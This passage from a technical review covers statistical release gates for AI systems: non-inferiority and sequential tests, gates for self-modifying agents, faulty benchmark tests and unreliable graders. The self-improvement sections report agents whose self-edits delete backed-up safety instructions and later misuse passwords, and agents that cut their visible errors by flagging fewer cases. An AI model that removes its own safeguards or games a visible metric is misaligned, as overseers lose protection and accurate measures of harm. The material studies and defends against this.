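The non-inferiority test needs no correction for the number of slices. A harmful candidate has at least one slice on which its loss is larger than the margin. To be promoted, it must pass the test on that slice, and its chance of passing is at most 5%. Having to pass on the other slices as well cannot raise its chance of promotion. This holds even if the results on different slices are correlated.

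Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, worked this out for goods that must meet several standards. Upholstery fabric, for example, has nine standards for properties such as strength, colourfastness and flammability. A buyer who wants at most a 5% risk of accepting bad fabric can test each property at the 5% level and buy only if the fabric passes all nine tests. The risk is highest when the fabric narrowly misses one standard and is very good on the rest, much like the harmful candidate in the simulation.

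This protection makes good candidates more likely to fail. Zhang and colleagues also simulated a candidate that was one point better than the reference on every slice. It passed the non-inferiority test 96% of the time with one slice, 69% with eight and 24% with 32. Good systems fail the twelve-probe gate for the same reason.

Overlap between slices reduces the problem. When the same random draws decided the results on all 32 slices, the good candidate passed 96% of the time. More data also helps. With 2,048 items per slice, the good candidate passed practically every time. To have an 80% chance of passing 32 independent slices, a candidate needs a 99.3% chance of passing each one. That takes about 2.7 times as many items per slice as an 80% chance of passing each one.

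Developers can add items or drop slices that matter little, rather than loosen the test on each slice. FDA's 2022 guidance on drug trials with several endpoints (the outcomes that a trial measures) gives similar advice for drugs that must work on two endpoints. If a trial has an 80% chance of success on each, and the two are independent, its chance of success on both is only 64%. The guidance still rejects looser tests, because they would weaken the evidence on each endpoint. It recommends larger trials and warns against requiring success on more than two endpoints without a strong clinical reason.

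### Many candidates

A developer who tests many candidates and releases any that passes does need a correction, because each candidate adds another chance of a false acceptance. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 harmful candidates, each with a loss of 2.05 points against a margin of 2. Each had less than a 4% chance of passing the non-inferiority test, but at least one passed in 97.5% of simulation runs. Drug trials have the same problem when success on any one endpoint is enough. The FDA calculates that a useless drug with a 2.5% chance of seeming to work on each of ten independent endpoints has about a 22% chance of seeming to work on at least one.

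There are several remedies:

- Divide the 5% by the number of candidates. In the simulation, this reduced harmful releases from 97.5% to 3.0%.
- Fix an order in advance, test the candidates in that order, and stop at the first failure. Before any harmful candidate can be released, the first harmful one in the order must pass, and the chance of that is at most 5%. *Learn then Test* (2021) found that this method usually detects more than dividing the 5% does. A poor order can stop the search before it reaches the best candidate.
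- Choose one candidate using other data, then test only that one, once.

*TestPrism* (2026) describes a release that followed the last method. The developers picked the best new strategy for their AI agent on a development set, froze it, and compared it with the old strategy on 100 fresh tasks. The new strategy solved 12 tasks that the old one failed, and failed two that the old one solved. A result at least this favorable would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, so they adopted the new strategy. Their rule was stricter than a non-inferiority test because it required a significant gain. A strategy only as good as the old one would have passed at most 5% of the time.

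Fresh data can change the result considerably. Schröder's original exam had 889 questions, all of which the untrained model had failed in four attempts. After one round of training, the model's correct answers rose from 12 to between 92 and 131, depending on the training run. On a new exam of 2,340 questions that Schröder hadn't selected this way, the same round raised the average score only from 8.3% to 8.7%. The next two rounds raised it more, to 13.8% and then 16.7%.

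### A test with too few images

Zhang and colleagues also tried their procedure on 1,797 small images of handwritten digits. They treated each of the ten digits as a slice, with a margin of 3 points. They trained a small network, trained it further on only the digits 0 to 4, and then blended the weights of the two versions in various proportions. The extra training reduced accuracy from 94.8% to 73.0%. The blends they chose on separate development images scored about 95%, roughly the same as the old network, but the procedure still kept the old network in all five runs.

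They then repeated the experiment with extra training on all ten digits. This raised accuracy to 95.9%, and the chosen blends also scored better than the old network on average. The procedure again kept the old network in all five runs.

The reason was that the release test had only 35 to 37 images of each digit. The test used Hoeffding's inequality, which is very cautious because its bound has to hold for any scores within a known range. With 36 images, the inequality adds 41 points to the observed loss. To pass, a candidate would have had to beat the old network by 38 points on every digit, but the old network was already right more than 90% of the time, so even a perfect network would have failed.

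Reducing the 41 points to 3 would take about 6,700 images of each digit. A test based on flips would need far fewer. If the two networks disagreed on 4% of images, about 600 images of each digit would give an equally good candidate an 80% chance of passing on all ten. But 36 images are too few for that test as well, since losing no answers on 36 images is still compatible with a loss rate of up to 8%.

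### Keeping the old model

When a candidate fails, the procedure keeps the old model's exact saved weights. The old model doesn't have to pass the test, because its loss against itself is zero by definition. A fresh run may still fail, because some verdicts will flip. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend reusing the old model's recorded outputs, or stating explicitly that it passes because it is the same model.

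This rule prevents a gate from rejecting the system already in use for being worse than itself, but it protects only against getting worse. If the old model has a serious fault, users have to live with it until the developer has enough data to promote a candidate that fixes it.

The 5% limit applies to all attempts, including those where the old model is kept. The share of harmful candidates among those released can be much higher. In the simulation with 32 slices, the non-inferiority test promoted 2.6% of harmful candidates and 24% of good ones. If 90 of 100 candidates are harmful and 10 are good, the test promotes about 2.3 harmful ones and 2.4 good ones, so nearly half of the releases are harmful.

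A developer can also keep the old model for some requests only. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested this on five upgrades of open models, such as the one from Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2. Each upgrade raised average accuracy, by 4 to 20 points, but turned some right answers into wrong ones. They sent back to the old model the 10% of requests that seemed most at risk of such an error. Only one of the three cases they discuss showed a clear net gain, of three more correct answers on 164 programming problems, or 1.8 points. Sending a request back discards the new model's answer, which is often the better one. Sheng and Lu also chose the risk signal after seeing the results, so a developer who had to choose it in advance might do worse.

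### Verdicts between pass and fail

A pass-fail gate gives the same verdict when a candidate is worse as when the test is too small to tell. For tests against a fixed standard, *AgentAssay* adds a third verdict. An agent passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for its success rate is at or above the required rate, and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. If the required rate is 85%, an agent that succeeds in 90% of its runs gets an inconclusive result after 50 or 100 runs and passes after 200.

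A developer who gets an inconclusive result can add runs. But repeating the ordinary test after each addition until the agent passes raises the false acceptance rate, as testing many candidates does. A sequential test accounts for the repeated checks. After each run, it compares how likely the results so far would be at an acceptable success rate and at an unacceptable one, and it stops once the ratio of these likelihoods crosses a limit fixed in advance. In the framework's example, which separates a 90% success rate from an 80% one, a good agent needs about 50 runs on average, roughly half as many as in a fixed-length test.

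*AGO AI Quality Gate* describes a gate that an IT consulting firm uses for systems that answer questions from a company's documents. Its verdicts are "promote", "manual review", "block" and "not evaluable". A serious failure in any test case, such as leaked personal data, blocks the release. A lesser failure, or a case without any measurements, sends the release to manual review. If no case has measurements, the verdict is "not evaluable".

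These rules for individual cases still allow no failures. In AGO's simulations, described below, the reference passes 86.5% of cases on average. It would pass every case in a battery of 20, and so avoid manual review, only about 5% of the time.

AGO also compares the candidate's overall pass rate with the reference's by calculating a regression risk:

ρ = P(p_B < p_A − δ | data).

Here p_A and p_B are the true pass rates of the reference and the candidate, and δ is the margin, normally 3 points. The calculation starts by treating every pass rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After k passes in n cases, the true rate has a beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k. The program draws many pairs of rates, one for each system, and ρ is the share of pairs in which the candidate is more than 3 points worse. (It draws the rates separately for each category of cases and takes their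 weighted average.) If the reference passes 90 of 100 cases and the candidate 85, ρ is about 66%.

By default, AGO blocks a candidate when ρ is at least 80% and sends it to manual review when ρ is at least 50% but below 80%. A stricter setting starts manual review at 40%. With a reasonable number of cases, each release rule at the start of this section corresponds closely to a cut-off on ρ. Promoting a candidate when ρ is below 50% is nearly the same as checking that the observed loss is within the margin, because ρ is about 50% when the observed loss equals the margin. A 5% cut-off would be close to a non-inferiority test, and a 95% cut-off would be close to "no harm detected". *AgentAssay* offers the same formula as an alternative check, but with the error rates in its sequential example, an agent passes only if ρ is below 10%.

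Zeloni and colleagues, who developed AGO, simulated candidates that were five points worse than the reference, unchanged, or five points better. The table shows how often the stricter setting promoted them, with the rate for the observed-loss rule in brackets:

| Cases | Five points worse | Unchanged | Five points better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% (42%) | 51% (60%) | 72% (77%) |
| 50 | 35% (38%) | 61% (68%) | 85% (90%) |
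| 200 | 22% (29%) | 76% (82%) | 99% (99.8%) |

Across test sizes from 20 to 200 cases, AGO blocked or sent to review 24% to 49% of unchanged systems and still promoted 22% to 35% of the worse ones. The default setting promoted 30% to 44% of the worse ones, about as many as the observed-loss rule did, as expected from the 50% cut-off.

With a 5% cut-off and 200 cases, AGO would promote only about 2% of the worse systems, but also only about 22% of the unchanged ones. An unchanged system would need about 1,600 cases to have an 80% chance of promotion at that cut-off. Comparing the two systems case by case would reduce this number, but AGO treats their results as independent even when both have answered the same questions. Zeloni and colleagues defend this as cautious because it sends more candidates to manual review. However, it also exaggerates the uncertainty about clearly worse candidates,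 which makes AGO less likely to block them.

The benefit of manual review depends on the reviewers, whom the simulations don't model. With 200 cases, AGO sent 42% of the worse systems to review. If reviewers approved half of those, 43% of the worse systems would be released in total, compared with 29% under the observed-loss rule.

A middle verdict may also go unused. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a gate for a marketing assistant with the verdicts "promote", "hold" and "rollback". The gate holds a release if an observed rate falls short of its required level, and rolls it back if the rate is below 70% of that level. In 38 runs it promoted 36 times, rolled back twice and never held. The required task success rate was 80% and the observed rate never fell below 91.5%, so a drop from 98% to 81% would not have triggered a hold. Two of the promotions came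 from runs with only 13 cases. All 13 succeeded in each run, but that is compatible with a failure rate of up to 21%, so both runs would have been inconclusive under *AgentAssay*'s rule.

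## Agents that modify themselves: a tolerance that rejected the correct change

Some AI agents improve themselves by editing their own instructions, tools or code. After each edit, a gate compares the new version with the current one, and if the new version passes, it becomes the reference for the next edit. An agent may repeat this hundreds of times. These gates usually require evidence of an improvement, while a non-inferiority test only has to rule out a loss.

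*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) simulates such a gate for an agent that screens the owners of companies applying for credit. Each case is an alert that an owner's name matches that of, say, a politician or someone in negative news reports. The agent should flag the case if that type of match counts and the owner holds at least 25% through the first company in a chain of ownership.

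Then the regulator reinterprets the rule. In the hardest version, the agent has to multiply the stakes along the chain. An owner with 50% of a company that holds 40% of the applicant now counts as owning 20%, so the agent should no longer flag the case. The old version of the agent still flags it, so its false alarms rise.

A program then proposes changes. It can move the threshold, stop counting one type of match, or replace the whole check with another from a library. The gate tests each proposal on about 8,000 past cases, relabelled under the new rule, and accepts it only if it meets two conditions:

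- It significantly reduces the kind of error that prompted it, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for the reduction lies above zero.
- It gives wrong answers on at most 0.5% of the cases that the current version gets right.

In one run, the first proposal was to stop counting formal designations, one of the five types of match. This removed 287 false alarms and added four, so it easily met the first condition. But the agent would also have cleared designated owners with large stakes, which broke 864 of 6,696 formerly correct cases (12.9%), so the gate rejected the proposal. The correct proposal, a check that multiplies the stakes, came many proposals later. It cut the false alarm rate by 26.3 percentage points and broke 21 formerly correct cases (0.31%), so the gate accepted it.

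### Why a correct change breaks correct answers

The 21 losses came from random errors, which the simulation creates by reversing 2% of the agent's answers. It reverses the same cases whichever version is running. If the old version would have flagged one of these cases wrongly, the reversal makes its answer right. The corrected version would have answered correctly, so the same reversal makes its answer wrong. A perfect change should therefore break about 2% of the cases whose answers it alters, which is why Akhtyamov calls a tolerance of zero unsatisfiable.

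The number of such losses depends on how many answers the change alters, but the gate's tolerance is a share of all formerly correct cases. The table shows the consequences for three versions of the ownership rule change. The first three columns of numbers are calculated from Akhtyamov's error rates, and the last two are simulated.

| Cases with longer ownership chains | Answers the correct change alters | Expected losses | Losses allowed at 0.5% | Runs repaired at 0.5% | Runs repaired at 1% |
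|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 700 | 14 | 36 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 50% | 1,190 | 24 | 33 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 70% | 1,690 | 34 | 31 | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

In the last row, the expected losses exceed the tolerance, so a perfect change should fail about 65% of the time. In the simulation, the gate rejected the exactly correct change 24 times, and five of the ten runs never recovered. Proposing the change again didn't help, because the same reversals affected the same cases each time. The average false alarm rate stayed at 18.1%, compared with 2.1% for an agent that had the correct rule from the start. Doubling the tolerance to 1% let all ten runs recover, and the gate still accepted no harmful changes.

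This kind of fixed tolerance is therefore most likely to block the largest repairs, which the agent needs most. Akhtyamov plans to scale the tolerance to the noise expected on the cases a candidate alters.

### Results without the gate

Akhtyamov also ran the simulation with a simpler rule, which accepted any change that reduced the visible errors in the latest 500 cases. Analysts review every case the agent flags but only 5% of those it clears, so most false alarms are visible and most missed cases are not. An agent can therefore reduce its visible errors by flagging fewer cases.

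Over 90 runs, the simple rule accepted 550 changes, of which 309 increased the true number of errors. In 49 of those runs, the final agent missed more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged. With the gate, the agent missed about 2% of those cases. The gate accepted 144 of the 7,449 proposed changes, and none of the accepted changes was harmful.

The gate had fully labelled past cases as well as a significance test, while the simple rule had only the visible errors. The 309 harmful changes therefore show the danger of hidden errors more than the value of a significance test. When Akhtyamov left the past cases labelled under the old rule, the gate rejected all 8,490 proposals, including the exactly correct change 470 times.

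Neither tolerance admitted a harmful change, but this is weak evidence that the gate is safe. Akhtyamov checked for harm on past cases from the same stream as those the gate used, so a change that passed on one set would almost always pass on the other. And because no harmful change got through, the simulation can't show how high the tolerance could be set before one would.

The simulation also used no language model. The agent was a fixed rule with random errors, and the proposals came from a random search through a list that included the right answer. A real model's errors change from run to run. If the simulation had redrawn its 2% of errors for each version, even an unchanged agent would have failed about 2% of the cases it had previously passed, well above both tolerances. The plain rerun of Llama 3.1 8B described earlier got 163 of 10,728 previously correct answers wrong, or 1.5%, which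 would also have exceeded both tolerances.

### What repetition does to a gate

The most common rule in self-improving agents is to accept any observed gain. So, Liu and Long (2026), in *Masked Erosion*, work out how this rule treats a change that does nothing. If the two versions get the same score with probability π, the new one scores higher with probability

(1 − π)/2,

because it is as likely to come out ahead as behind. A rule that demands strict improvement therefore accepts an identical system less than half the time. On batches of 40 tasks, the measured rate was 40%.

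This would mean a false rejection 60% of the time for a developer replacing an old model with an equally good one. The 40% pass rate is the bigger problem for an agent that keeps editing itself, because if it proposes 30 changes that do nothing, it will adopt about 12 of them. Some of its proposals will be slightly harmful, and many of those will pass too.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured this in small Qwen2.5 models that edited their own instructions for solving school mathematics problems. The gate used the same 40 problems throughout, and the models chose their words partly at random, so scores varied between runs. No large improvement was available, but the rule that accepts any gain still adopted 13 to 21 changes per run. In a separate check on 120 fresh problems, 72% to 100% of those changes did not raise accuracy. Gates based on a statistical test adopted fewer than one change per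 run.

A change that is false by this definition may be harmless. The largest model adopted about 13 changes per run, all of them false, and its accuracy stayed the same. The smallest model's accuracy fell by 4.9 percentage points. With only three runs per model, the size of the damage is uncertain, but the difference in the number of adopted changes is very large.

Larger models have the same problem. In *Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote changes to a system that answers questions about long chat histories. The gate accepted any change that did not lower the score on 100 separate questions. In one run it accepted six changes, but the final system was only one point better than the original. One change fixed 13 answers and broke four, but the last fixed seven and broke six, about what chance would produce. In another run, the gate accepted four changes and the system improved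 by ten points, so accepting several changes isn't a bad sign in itself.

Reusing the same test items also inflates the score. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) describes a study, planned in advance, in which Qwen models rewrote their own instructions and kept any change that raised their score. The final score on the reused items was 13 to 20 points higher than on fresh ones when the test had 16 items, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256.

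### A test that can stop at any time

Suppose a developer runs an ordinary McNemar test after every flip and accepts the change as soon as the result is significant at the 5% level. Within 20 flips, a change that does nothing would pass about 10% of the time, twice the intended rate, and more flips would raise its chance of passing further.

ZayxShawn's gate, PACE, lets the developer check the results after every item. It works like a series of bets. The gate starts with a wealth of 1 and runs both versions on the same items. At each flip, where only one version gets the item right, it bets half its wealth on the new version. A gain multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. The gate accepts the change as soon as its wealth reaches 20, and rejects it if the items run out first.

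Suppose the flips are two gains, one loss and then eight more gains:

| Flips so far | Gains | Losses | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.13 |
| 7 | 6 | 1 | 5.70 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 19.2 |
| 11 | 10 | 1 | 28.8 |

The gate accepts the change at the eleventh flip. Without the loss, eight gains would have been enough, since 1.5^8 is 25.6.

If the new version is no better, each flip is at best a fair bet. In a fair bet, the wealth is equally likely to grow or shrink by half, so on average it stays the same. No stopping rule can make a fair bet profitable on average, so the average final wealth is at most 1. If more than one in 20 worthless changes reached a wealth of 20, stopping there would push the average above 1, which is impossible. The false acceptance rate is therefore at most 5%, however often the developer checks. This result is called Ville's inequality.

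The limit applies to each change separately. An agent that proposes 30 worthless changes could still adopt one or two of them, far fewer than 12. The proof also assumes the change was fixed before the test. When an agent uses results on the same 40 problems to design its next change, the proof no longer covers the whole run, and ZayxShawn relies on experiments instead. A method that also limited false acceptances over a whole run sometimes missed the one real improvement available.

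Because PACE can stop early, it requires more evidence to accept a change. A McNemar test with a fixed number of items can accept a change after five gains and no losses, but PACE needs at least eight gains. With 40 problems, a change must therefore be at least 20 percentage points ahead when PACE accepts it.

More items don't always help when the gate bets half its wealth on each flip. A loss then cancels about 1.7 gains, so the wealth tends to shrink unless at least 63% of flips are gains. Between the standard Llama model and its version with 8-bit attention, 54% of flips favoured the better model. A real improvement of that kind would pass PACE at most about one time in seven, even with unlimited items, while the McNemar test easily detected the difference on 25,282 items. Smaller bets would let such improvements pass, but large improvements would then take longer to prove.

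It's also unclear how much the betting contributed to the results, because an ordinary paired test with a fixed number of items also rejected nearly all the false changes. When ZayxShawn planted one large improvement for the agents to find, both tests accepted only that improvement.

### Counting losses more heavily

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, combine a significance test with a limit on broken items, as Akhtyamov does, but they also count each loss as λ gains. Their gate accepts a change if it meets three conditions:

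- The gains outnumber λ times the losses.
- A one-sided test shows that the share of gains among flips is significantly above λ/(1 + λ), the share at which a change breaks even.
- The share of formerly correct items that the change breaks is below a set limit.

With λ = 1, the second condition is the McNemar test. If a loss counts double, the break-even share is two thirds. The probability of seven straight gains by chance is then (2/3)^7, or 5.9%, so at the 5% level the gate requires eight straight gains instead of five.

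SAGE was compared with a rule that accepts any gain, on 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The changes SAGE accepted broke a smaller share of formerly correct items in 19 of them and the same share in the other. With DeepSeek-V4 on a set of mathematics problems, the share was 36.5% under the simpler rule and zero under SAGE. A gate that accepted nothing would also score zero on this measure, so the quality of the final agents is better evidence. SAGE's final agents scored higher in all 20 cases, by an average of 8.7 points. Comparing gains and losses item by item, without the significance test, gave 6.2 of those points.

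### A noise band from unchanged code

A paired test needs a right-or-wrong verdict on each item. Some agents instead get a single number from each experiment, such as a model's average error after training, and this result varies with the random seed (the number that determines the computer's random choices). *AUTOSCIENTISTS* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a system, AutoScientists, in which teams of AI agents search for better ways to train models. All the agents build on the best program found so far. If a program ranks best by luck, every later comparison uses a misleading reference, which Gao and colleagues call "champion pollution".

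To prevent this, the system measures how much the score of unchanged code varies. Whenever it runs the same program with two seeds, it records both scores, a and b. From n such pairs, it estimates the standard deviation of a single run:

σ = √(Σ(a − b)² / 2n).

The system starts using the noise estimate after three pairs and stops updating it after five. An improvement of more than 2σ passes immediately. A smaller one falls within the noise band, so the system runs the program again with a new seed and accepts it only if both runs beat the current best. These second runs also supply the pairs for the estimate, so comparing programs with themselves takes almost no extra computation.

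The band is less strict than it looks. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, or 1.41σ, because both scores vary. If the recorded best score is also from a single typical run, a program that changes nothing beats it by more than 2σ about 8% of the time. Including those that pass on the second run, about 35% of such programs get through, compared with 50% if the system accepted any gain. (In practice the rate is probably lower, because the recorded best score tends to be a lucky one that is hard to beat.)

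The lenient rule lets the system accumulate small gains. In a separate test with repeated seeds, Gao and colleagues found σ to be about 0.0007 on a language-model training task, measured in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. Starting from an already improved program, AutoScientists accepted seven changes in 93 experiments and lowered the score from 0.9777 to 0.9730. The average gain per change was about 0.0007, or one σ, so a rule that required more than 2σ would probably have rejected most of them.

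### The price in small gains

A test that resists noise also turns away small real improvements, because on a small test the two look alike. So and colleagues measured this trade-off most directly. They replayed two real improvements many times on batches of 40 tasks, and also counted how often each rule accepted the deletion of a safety instruction that another instruction still backed up. The McNemar test appears at three significance levels:

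| Rule | Deletion of a backed-up safeguard | Real gain of 7.5 points | Real gain of 27.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept any gain | 63% | 96% | 100% |
| McNemar test, 20% level | 17% | 54% | 98% |
| McNemar test, 10% level | 7% | 23% | 95% |
| McNemar test, 5% level | 4% | 8% | 91% |

At the usual 5% level, the test almost always accepts the large gain and almost always rejects the small one. On 40 tasks, a gain of 7.5 points is only three more correct answers, and the test requires at least five. No significance level in the table accepts most small gains while rejecting nearly all the deletions, so doing both would take a larger batch.

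The evidence from the other experiments is mixed:

- When ZayxShawn planted a medium improvement of about 18 points, PACE's agents gained 14 points on average. Accepting any gain brought the full 18, but 17% of the changes it adopted were harmful.
- Wang and colleagues acknowledge that SAGE can miss small but consistent gains. Its higher final scores suggest that this cost less than the bad changes it kept out.
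- Hu and Tang found that none of the stricter rules they tested beat accepting any gain over whole runs, even though most proposals after the first were harmful.

The last two results come from different models, tasks and rules, so they don't directly contradict each other. But a developer can't assume that a gate with fewer false acceptances will produce a better agent. Tolerating some false acceptances may be worthwhile if small improvements are common and bad changes are easy to undo, but if a bad change can do lasting harm, missing a few improvements is the smaller loss.

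Akhtyamov's simulation shows a different problem. The correct change was a very large improvement and easily passed the significance test, but it failed the limit on losses. Its expected loss was 0.54%, just above the 0.5% tolerance, so a larger sample would have made rejection more certain by bringing the observed loss closer to 0.54%.

### Real gains that remove safeguards

A gate can also accept a harmful change because the change brings a real gain in task success. In a study by So and colleagues, the agents' instructions contain four overlapping safeguards. In one test, the agent's notes include another user's password, and the safeguards tell the agent, for example, to check whose password it is. As long as one safeguard still works, deleting another causes almost no visible harm, so the gate's decision depends only on task success.

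A program proposed deleting one safeguard at a time. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the agent, these deletions hardly affected task success, and the rule that accepts any gain accepted 48% of them by chance. Under that rule, the agent ended up without adequate protection in five of six runs. The McNemar test accepted 4% of deletions, and the agent stayed protected in all six runs.

In a second test, the agent had to clean up a computer system in a limited number of steps, and the safeguards used up some of them. It completed 30% of ordinary tasks with all four safeguards and 100% with none. Deleting safeguards now brought real gains, so the McNemar test correctly accepted the deletions, and seven of 12 runs lost their protection.

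Larger batches made this worse. In an experiment by So and colleagues, one safeguard was adjusted so that it lowered task success by 15 points. All six runs kept the safeguard with batches of 20 tasks, because the McNemar test couldn't reliably detect the gain from removing it, but all six lost it with batches of 40. A larger batch reduces errors in measuring task success, but the developer also cared about safety, which the gate didn't measure.

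Checking each new version for harmful behaviour stops an agent from deleting its last working safeguard, but not from deleting the backups. The backups matter if the developer later runs the same instructions on a different model. When So and colleagues ran final versions that were still safe with DeepSeek on the weaker Qwen3-30B, those from gates without a significance test misused passwords in 30% of runs, compared with 0.4% for those from the McNemar gate.

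One remedy is to prevent the agent from changing safety instructions. In the clean-up test, protecting only the instruction to ask an owner before deleting anything kept all six runs safe and lowered task success by five points. Another remedy is to test every candidate with each safeguard removed in turn, and accept it only if the remaining safeguards still prevent harm. This also kept every run safe, but it lowered task success by 35 points because the agent had to keep three of the four safeguards.

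## Faulty probes and unreliable graders

A system may fail a probe because the probe is faulty or because the grader (the person, program or model that decides whether an answer passes) makes a mistake. These errors often repeat from run to run, so more runs or a higher tolerance won't reliably correct them.

### Tests that reject correct solutions

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in August 2024. Each comes from a real issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model is given a description of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a change. Automatic tests check that the change solves the issue and breaks nothing else. The change must pass every test, so each problem is itself a small pass-fail gate with zero tolerance.

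In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138, or 59.4%:

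- In 49 problems, the tests demanded details of the solution that the description never mentioned.
- In 26, the tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for.
- The other seven had various other faults.

One problem asks for a change to pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears in the original fix but not in the description. A correct solution that uses any other name crashes before the tests can check it. In another problem, the original fix dealt with three issues in the mathematics library sympy. The description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

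The 82 faulty problems make up 16% of the benchmark, and there may be more among the 362 unaudited ones. A single probe that always fails blocks every candidate. If a developer drew twelve problems at random, about two would be faulty on average, and the chance of drawing none would be at most 11%.

Faulty probes can also favour the wrong system. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that was missing from the description, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled it from the software's release notes. An equally good programmer who hadn't seen the notes would probably have failed.

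### What a known correct solution can catch

A common way to check a probe is to run a known correct solution through it. If the solution fails, something is wrong with the test or the computer it runs on. For example, a program may be missing or the time limit may be too short. Set-up matters even on a well-known benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch uses only the 484 problems it has validated on its own infrastructure.

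But the original fixes would pass the pylint and sympy tests, because each fix included its own tests. The pylint fix has the function name that its tests import, and the sympy fix deals with all three issues. To find such faults, the developer needs another correct solution, written by someone who has seen only the description. To find tests that are too lenient, the developer needs solutions known to be wrong, like the deliberately broken work that Bhardwaj and colleagues used.

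Careful reading can also miss faults. Three experts had reviewed each of the 1,699 problems for such faults before OpenAI chose the 500. The later audit started from problems that a strong model kept failing, which helped it find faults but made it unlikely to find tests that accept wrong solutions.

### The same answers with a different grader

If a grader wrongly fails 2% of good answers and its errors are independent, a flawless system has only a 78% chance (0.98^12) of passing all twelve probes.

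Many graders make far more errors than that. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, studied Garak, an open-source tool that attacks a language model and reports how often the attacks succeed. They ran 25 kinds of attack on three models and collected about 23,000 answers. Garak's own graders, most of which look for fixed words or patterns, judged each answer, and so did the language model Grok-4.1.

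The answers were identical, but the two sets of verdicts differed on more than 5% of them in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. A grader that looks for typical refusal phrases may count a refusal worded differently as a successful attack. A candidate that refuses as reliably as the reference, but in different words, could then seem much more dangerous.

To find out which grader was right, Erez and colleagues had a third model, GPT-5.2, judge the answers in the 22 categories. Garak's graders agreed with it 72% of the time and Grok 89%. In one category Garak's grader agreed only 2% of the time, so reversing its verdicts would have raised agreement to 98%. But in four categories Garak's graders agreed with GPT-5.2 more often than Grok did. A majority vote of three language models agreed with GPT-5.2 88% of the time, slightly less than Grok alone.

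GPT-5.2, which supplied the reference verdicts, also made mistakes on 200 answers that the paper's first author labelled by hand. It wrongly counted ten as successful attacks and missed four real ones. Because of this 7% error rate, Grok's true accuracy could be several points above or below 89%.

### When the grader changes version

Developers who use a language model as a grader will eventually replace it with a newer version. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested how this affects the results by having old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals, more than 200 for each pair, with the same instructions. The table shows how far the average score moved, in standard deviations, and how much of the top 30% of proposals changed. Some of the top 30% changes even when the same version scores the proposals twice, so the last column gives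 only the additional turnover from the new version.

| Grader | Average score | Top 30% replaced | Added by the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (may be chance) | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

The new Mistral version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though it still wrote specific comments on each. It had almost stopped distinguishing good proposals from bad, but someone who checked only the average score would have thought it had just become more lenient. The old version was also unreliable, since most of the 59% turnover would have occurred without the upgrade.

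In a later comparison, GPT-5.5 graded more strictly than GPT-5.4, and a third of the proposals met the acceptance threshold with only one of the two graders. Adjusting the scores reduced this share to 19%.

Zhang and Yang propose a check that takes about 200 gradings before a developer switches to a new version of a grader. The old and new versions both score a small set of items, some of known quality. If the new version gives most items the same score or barely separates good from bad, the developer shouldn't use it. If its ranking of the items differs from the old version's by more than a rerun would explain, the developer should rescore everything or keep the old version. If only the average score has changed, adjusting the scores is enough.

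They chose the cut-offs for these decisions after seeing much of the data, so the procedure has had little independent testing. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 disagreed on only 12.5% of the items in the small set, far less than on the full set of proposals. Verdicts on safety probes may also be more stable than scores for research proposals, where quality is a matter of degree.

If a developer grades the reference system with an old version of the grader and the candidate with a new one, they can't tell whether a difference in scores comes from the system or the grader. Saving the reference system's answers avoids this problem, because the new grader can then grade both sets.

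### Correcting the failure rate

If a developer knows how often a grader errs, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 can correct the measured failure rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models. The grader's sensitivity, Se, is the share of bad answers that it fails, and its specificity, Sp, is the share of good answers that it passes. If the true failure rate is p, the grader reports a rate of

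f = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p).

Solving for p gives

p = (f + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1).

Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, and a system gives 50 bad answers in 1,000 runs. On average the grader fails 45 of the bad answers and 19 of the 950 good ones, so the measured failure rate is 6.4%. The formula recovers the true rate, since (0.064 − 0.02)/0.88 = 0.05. With this grader, the system passes the twelve-probe gate 45% of the time, compared with 54% with a perfect grader.

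The developer can adjust the limit instead of the result, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does. Its method would turn a limit of 5% into 0.02 + 0.88 × 0.05, or 6.4%.

When the same grader judges the reference and the candidate, the observed difference averages 0.88 times the true one, so a five-point margin becomes 4.4 points. This holds only if the grader errs equally often on both systems, and a grader that searches for refusal phrases may not.

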